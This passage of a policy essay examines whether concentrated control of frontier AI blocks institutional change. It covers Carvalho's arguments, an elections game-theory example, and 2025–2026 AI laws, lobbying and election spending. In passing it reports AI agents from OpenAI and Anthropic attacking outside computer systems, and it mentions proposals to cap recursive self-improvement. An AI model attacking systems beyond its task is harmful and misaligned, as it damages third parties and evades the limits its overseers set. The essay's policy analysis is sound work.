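Events since January 2025 have not followed this path closely. Several developers compete at the frontier, and open-weight models are usually only months behind. The US government has not merged with the leading companies either. In June 2026, the Commerce Department's licensing order led Anthropic to switch off its best models for everyone, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a single complex that protects its members.

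Carvalho also considers a world in which AGI is cheap and anyone can run it, which he thought had become more likely after DeepSeek released R1. A few companies could then no longer threaten to cut off countries' access to AGI. But profits might go to large companies that sell services built on AI, and a government could still create a monopoly by citing security to restrict who may use advanced AI.

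Carvalho worries most that the rich would stop needing other people, which cheap AI would not prevent. This goes further than the intelligence curse argument. A family that owns a car factory now sells cars and uses the money to pay for food, cleaners and teachers, and the state taxes these transactions. With advanced robots, the family could switch the factory to making household robots and have them grow food on its own land. It would then buy and sell very little, leaving the state few transactions to tax. Even feudal lords needed peasants, stewards and blacksmiths, and had obligations to them in return.

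This part of the scenario is much less convincing than the part about exemptions. Even a very rich family would need chips, metals and medicines that it could not make on its own estate. Carvalho suggests that rich families might trade these goods only among themselves. The owners of mines, chip factories and power stations would then have to give up nearly all their other customers.

Finally, Carvalho argues that people could become less capable as AI improves. If an AI programmer is better than 85% of human programmers, students have less reason to learn programming, so the same AI may outperform 95% of the next generation even if it does not improve. He fears that the decline could spread from one skill to others as young people lose teachers and role models. The effect on institutions would be indirect but serious, because people who depend on AI to understand the economy would find it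 harder to judge whether a proposed reform would help them.

### Why rivals sometimes want rules

Elites have often accepted elections because elections let them share power without fighting over it. Carvalho worries that AI could unite the interests of a small elite, which would then no longer need elections.

For example, suppose two groups compete for power. Governing is worth 100 to either of them, and being in opposition under an elected government is worth 40. If they fight instead, the loser gets nothing and the winner gets only 80, because fighting is destructive. If each group has an even chance of winning either way, elections are worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 40 = 70 to each and fighting is worth 0.5 × 80 = 40, so both prefer elections.

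Now suppose that one group controls much better AI and has a 95% chance of winning a fight. Fighting is then worth 0.95 × 80 = 76 to that group, more than the 70 it can expect from elections. In this example, the group would prefer fighting if its chance of winning were above 87.5%, so a modest lead in AI would leave elections in place, but something close to a decisive strategic advantage would not.

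Competition between elites only partly protects citizens. Rival elites might agree to share power and exclude everyone else, as the merchants and landowners of eighteenth-century Britain largely did. Citizens gain more when rival groups need their votes, money or labour to win. If AI made all of these less useful, the rivals would have less reason to offer citizens anything in return for their support.

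### Keeping change possible

Carvalho's main proposal is to change the purpose of competition policy. American authorities now judge a merger mostly by its effect on customers. Senator John Sherman, who drafted the country's first federal competition law in 1890, also worried about political power, and compared a man who controlled an industry to a king. Carvalho wants the authorities to ask how much of the economy each person or organisation controls.

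Ordinary measures of market share can miss this kind of control. Suppose an investor owns 51% of a company worth $100 billion. That company owns 51% of ten others worth $10 billion each, and each of those owns 51% of ten more worth $1 billion each. The investor controls companies worth $300 billion in total but has a claim to only about 30% of their profits. If all these companies are in different industries, no market has to look concentrated. Special voting rights can also separate control from ownership, as they do for Anthropic's founders.

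Carvalho also suggests choosing some legislators by lot, as ancient Athens did for its councils and many countries still do for juries. An AI company could not finance these legislators' election campaigns, although it could lobby them once they took their seats. Carvalho accepts that they would have less expertise and be less accountable to voters. He thinks this would matter less than it does today because AI could supply the expertise. But legislators who relied on AI for advice would have to trust whoever controlled it, unless they could compare answers from several independent developers' systems.

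## How AI developers have affected new rules since 2025

Since 2025, governments in the United States and Europe have adopted several sets of rules for frontier AI, and developers have spent heavily to influence them. Evidence that the leading developers blocked, weakened or wrote these rules would support the claim that concentrated control limits institutional change. Binding rules that burden these developers would count against it.

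A developer with billions in revenue can easily pay for an annual audit, so its support for audits is weak evidence that it would accept rules that threaten its position. The political replacement effect, the tendency of power holders to block changes that could remove them, predicts much stronger resistance to rules that would let officials shut down the developer's models or restrict its research.

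| Measure | What it requires of frontier developers | Binding on them? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Publish a safety plan and report serious incidents | Yes |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 (2026) | Nothing, since they regulate auditors | No |
| Illinois' SB 315 (2026) | Publish a safety plan and hire an outside auditor every year | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | Publish a safety plan and report serious incidents | Yes, from January 2027 |
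| EU rules on general-purpose models | Document models, and reduce serious risks from the most capable ones | Yes |
| White House accord (2026) | Set up internal controls, outside evaluation and a board committee | No |

### Audits in California

California's legislators have repeatedly tried to require independent audits of AI developers. An early version of SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an outside auditor every year, but the enacted version did not, according to *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a later bill by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Legislators also removed an audit requirement from a law on companion chatbots. The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology groups opposed another audit bill, arguing that AI auditing hardly existed as a profession and had no comprehensive standards. Their objection has merit, but few people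 will train as AI auditors while no developer has to hire one.

SB 813 and AB 1405, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, address that objection. From 2029, anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with state law must register with the state. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, auditors may not review their own earlier work or have interests that would impair their judgement. SB 813 also creates an optional state credential for auditors with proven expertise in AI risks. Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor, and the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) explicitly excludes such a duty.

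CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that the bill changed a great deal before it passed. Under the 2025 version, if a private body had certified a model, courts would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care. Legislators removed this presumption, which would have been a valuable defence against lawsuits. By July 2026, the bill proposed a seven-member state commission to write safety standards. The Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not know enough about every use of AI. Legislators then dropped the commission and gave a smaller role to an existing agency, which must set up working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

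Developers therefore lost a legal protection, and the business groups got rid of the commission. It is hard to blame the leading developers for the commission's removal, since OpenAI supported both bills, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them. But a company can endorse a bill publicly and leave the opposition to its trade association, so its endorsement may not reflect everything it wants.

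Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. After AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic attacked outside computer systems, he returned to some of that bill's ideas, including a "kill switch" for dangerous models, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). He also wanted to widen SB 53's definition of a reportable incident to cover such attacks.

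The recommendations that Newsom's expert panel made on 18 November would place much stricter requirements on developers. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that, under the recommendations, state officials could order an emergency shutdown, independent auditors would have to test models, and developers would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. The panel also suggested that officials might choose each developer's auditor. A staff member at METR, which evaluates models, had told legislators that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the developers that hire them.

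The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, which Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes as an AI model designing its own successor without human input. A cap would restrict research that the leading developers consider central to their future. Anthropic's chief global affairs officer welcomed the report for advancing discussion of issues such as independent evaluation, but this falls short of supporting a cap. The next legislature will decide whether to adopt any of these proposals. The leading developers' reaction to the shutdown power and the cap will be a much better test of their influence than their support for SB 813.

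### Illinois, New York and the European Union

Illinois went further than California by requiring outside audits. SB 315 applies to developers of large models with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each developer must give an outside auditor all the material the auditor reasonably needs and publish a summary of the findings. The state's attorney general and emergency agency can read the full report. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. By September, Jefferson Public Radio counted Illinois among the states with a frontier AI law. SB 315 is binding and imposes real costs, but because two leading developers supported it, it does not show that a state can impose rules they oppose.

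New York's RAISE Act was clearly diluted before it became law, though it still binds developers. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 required developers to ensure that their models did not create an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or of losses above $1 billion, according to Popular Information's *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections*. Before signing it that December, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought the law closer to California's SB 53 and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. A political group funded partly by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later spent millions to keep the law's author, Alex Bores, out of Congress.

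The European Union has stronger penalties. Under its AI Act of 2024, the European Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of $50 billion could owe up to $1.5 billion. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since August 2026. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a voluntary code on how to comply with the Act, but Meta refused.

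Another part of the AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as choosing job applicants. In July 2026 the EU postponed most of these duties until December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review. The delay is weak evidence of the leading developers' power because it mainly helps companies that build or use AI for these purposes. Dozens of European companies had also asked for a pause in 2025, including Airbus and Mistral, a French developer well behind the leaders.

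### The White House accord

The federal government has been much friendlier to the developers. On 29 September 2026, Brockman and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a one-page accord with President Trump. Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities, have an internal team check the controls, hire an outside evaluator and appoint an independent board committee to oversee the work. But the accord is voluntary. As Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, it names no common auditor and no testing method, and the companies will meet among themselves to develop standards.

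This accord is the clearest example since 2025 of leading developers writing their own rules. ABP Live's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' AI Accord* reports that Trump approvingly described the arrangement as "self-policing", although the accord's text leaves room for later laws. The companies' power may not have produced the accord, because Trump opposed strict regulation anyway. A president with different views might have rejected the same proposal.

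Congress has been harder to persuade. AI companies lobbied for a ban on state AI rules, according to a Financial Times article summarised in Fakti.bg's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US*. KGTV's *California's AI laws* reports that an attempt in Congress to stop states from regulating AI failed in 2025, and that Trump then signed an executive order against state AI laws. The order did not stop California from passing its 2026 laws.

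A federal alternative exists only as a draft. In June 2026, a Republican and a Democrat in the House of Representatives proposed the Great American AI Act, under which licensed auditors would check large developers twice a year. OpenAI has since called for mandatory national rules based on what a model can do.

### Lobbying and elections

American companies must report what they spend on federal lobbying. Nvidia reported $6.04 million for the first nine months of 2026, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Adding Infobae's third-quarter figures to the half-year totals in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) gives $5.64 million for Anthropic and $3.75 million for OpenAI. Nvidia uses a different accounting method, so its figure isn't strictly comparable. Meta spent $7.1 million in the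 first quarter alone, according to Fortune (2026).

These sums are records for the AI companies but tiny for businesses of their size. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent about $1 on federal lobbying for every $8,000 of revenue. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) notes that the filings list the topics a company lobbied on and the amount it spent, but not which side it took or whether it succeeded.

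Election spending is more informative because the developers funded opposing sides. Super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts on American elections, formed two rival networks for the 2026 midterms. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* lists the main donors, and NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports the results.

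| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light national rules | Stricter oversight |
| Main donors | Brockman and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Anthropic, which gave about half |
| Midterm spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future's better record is misleading, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. It fought hardest against Bores, who lost his primary even though Public First spent $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent only about $8 million opposing him. But OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned donation of $25 million. In Florida, Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship and then supported state AI rules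 that the group's donors opposed.

Meta also planned to put $65 million into its own groups for state elections, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). Gold reported in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (2025) that one of these groups aimed partly to counter state regulation.

Voters were moving the other way. In NBC's exit poll, two thirds said AI would do society more harm than good. Scott Wiener, the author of SB 53, won a seat in Congress with Public First's help. But opponents of regulation need less support than its advocates. A bill usually needs 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators can block it, and the president can veto a bill that passes. Developers who want no federal law can therefore succeed even if many of the candidates they back lose.

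### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Companies can also weaken their own rules. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not make its models adequately safe. In February 2026 a new version removed the unconditional promise. According to Semafor, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

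Competition is the obvious explanation for abandoning the pledge, since a developer that pauses alone loses customers to its rivals. A monopolist would not have had this reason, but it might have had others, such as impatient investors. Its customers also could not have switched to a more careful supplier if they objected.

The pledge was also easy to change because no law required Anthropic to keep it. A law that applied to every frontier developer would have removed much of the competitive disadvantage of pausing. A developer that wants to be careful therefore has a reason to support regulation, and Anthropic's campaign for binding rules is more consistent with its change of policy than it first appears.

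### Two explanations for companies that support regulation

Economists have long been suspicious of companies that ask for regulation. George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit, a pattern now called regulatory capture. Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed in 1983 that a company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its rivals' costs more.

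Suppose that complying with a safety law costs any developer $10 million a year. That is 0.02% of revenue for a company earning $50 billion, 2% for one earning $500 million and 20% for one earning $50 million. The largest company might support the law just to get rid of the smallest. With an exemption below $500 million, as in Illinois, the smallest company pays nothing, so the law no longer keeps it out. But a company just above the threshold still spends a much larger share of its revenue than the largest company does, so the exemption removes only part of the largest company's advantage.

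The more favourable explanation is that developers accept oversight because they think the danger is real. In 2024, Anthropic expected testing to become a legal requirement eventually but wanted to work out the details first. By June 2026, Amodei wanted the government to regulate frontier models as it does aircraft, with mandatory tests and the power to block a release. The July attack on Hugging Face cannot explain this change or the two companies' support for Illinois' audits, because both came before it. More capable models might explain the change, but Anthropic also grew from a small challenger into one of the leaders between 2024 and 2026, and a leader gains more from rules that slow down newcomers.

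Companies' positions on the details of a law would be better evidence of their motives. A company trying to keep out rivals would resist exemptions for small developers and favour high fixed costs, such as expensive licences. One that sincerely wanted oversight would accept burdens that fell mainly on itself, such as a fee that rose with its revenue, auditors it could not choose and legal responsibility for harm. OpenAI's and Anthropic's support for SB 315, which exempts small developers, fits a sincere wish for oversight better than an attempt to keep out rivals. Their position on California's proposed research cap would be more revealing, because the cap would mostly restrict developers whose AI can already do much of the research.

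A company could also have both motives. Amodei may both believe that mandatory testing would prevent a disaster and know that Anthropic can afford it better than a new competitor could. For legislators, the motive matters less than whether the law exempts companies too small to pose the danger and whether the auditors are independent.

### What changes with several leaders

All these cases come from an industry with several leading developers, and a monopoly might affect rules very differently. Anthropic provided about half of Public First's money. If one company had absorbed both Anthropic and OpenAI, candidates who wanted stricter rules might have lost their largest source of funds. Legislators would also have had no rival developer to tell them whether a proposed safety test was practical.

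Several leading developers can still act together when their interests coincide, as they did in signing the White House accord. But agreement among them is fragile, because each has a reason to support rules that suit it better than they suit its rivals.

Rules are also easier to enforce when customers have alternatives. When the Commerce Department's order led Anthropic to switch off its best models in June 2026, American businesses could turn to OpenAI or Google. If a single developer supplied all of them, an emergency shutdown could stop hospitals, banks and government offices from working, and officials might be afraid to order one even if they had the legal power to do so.
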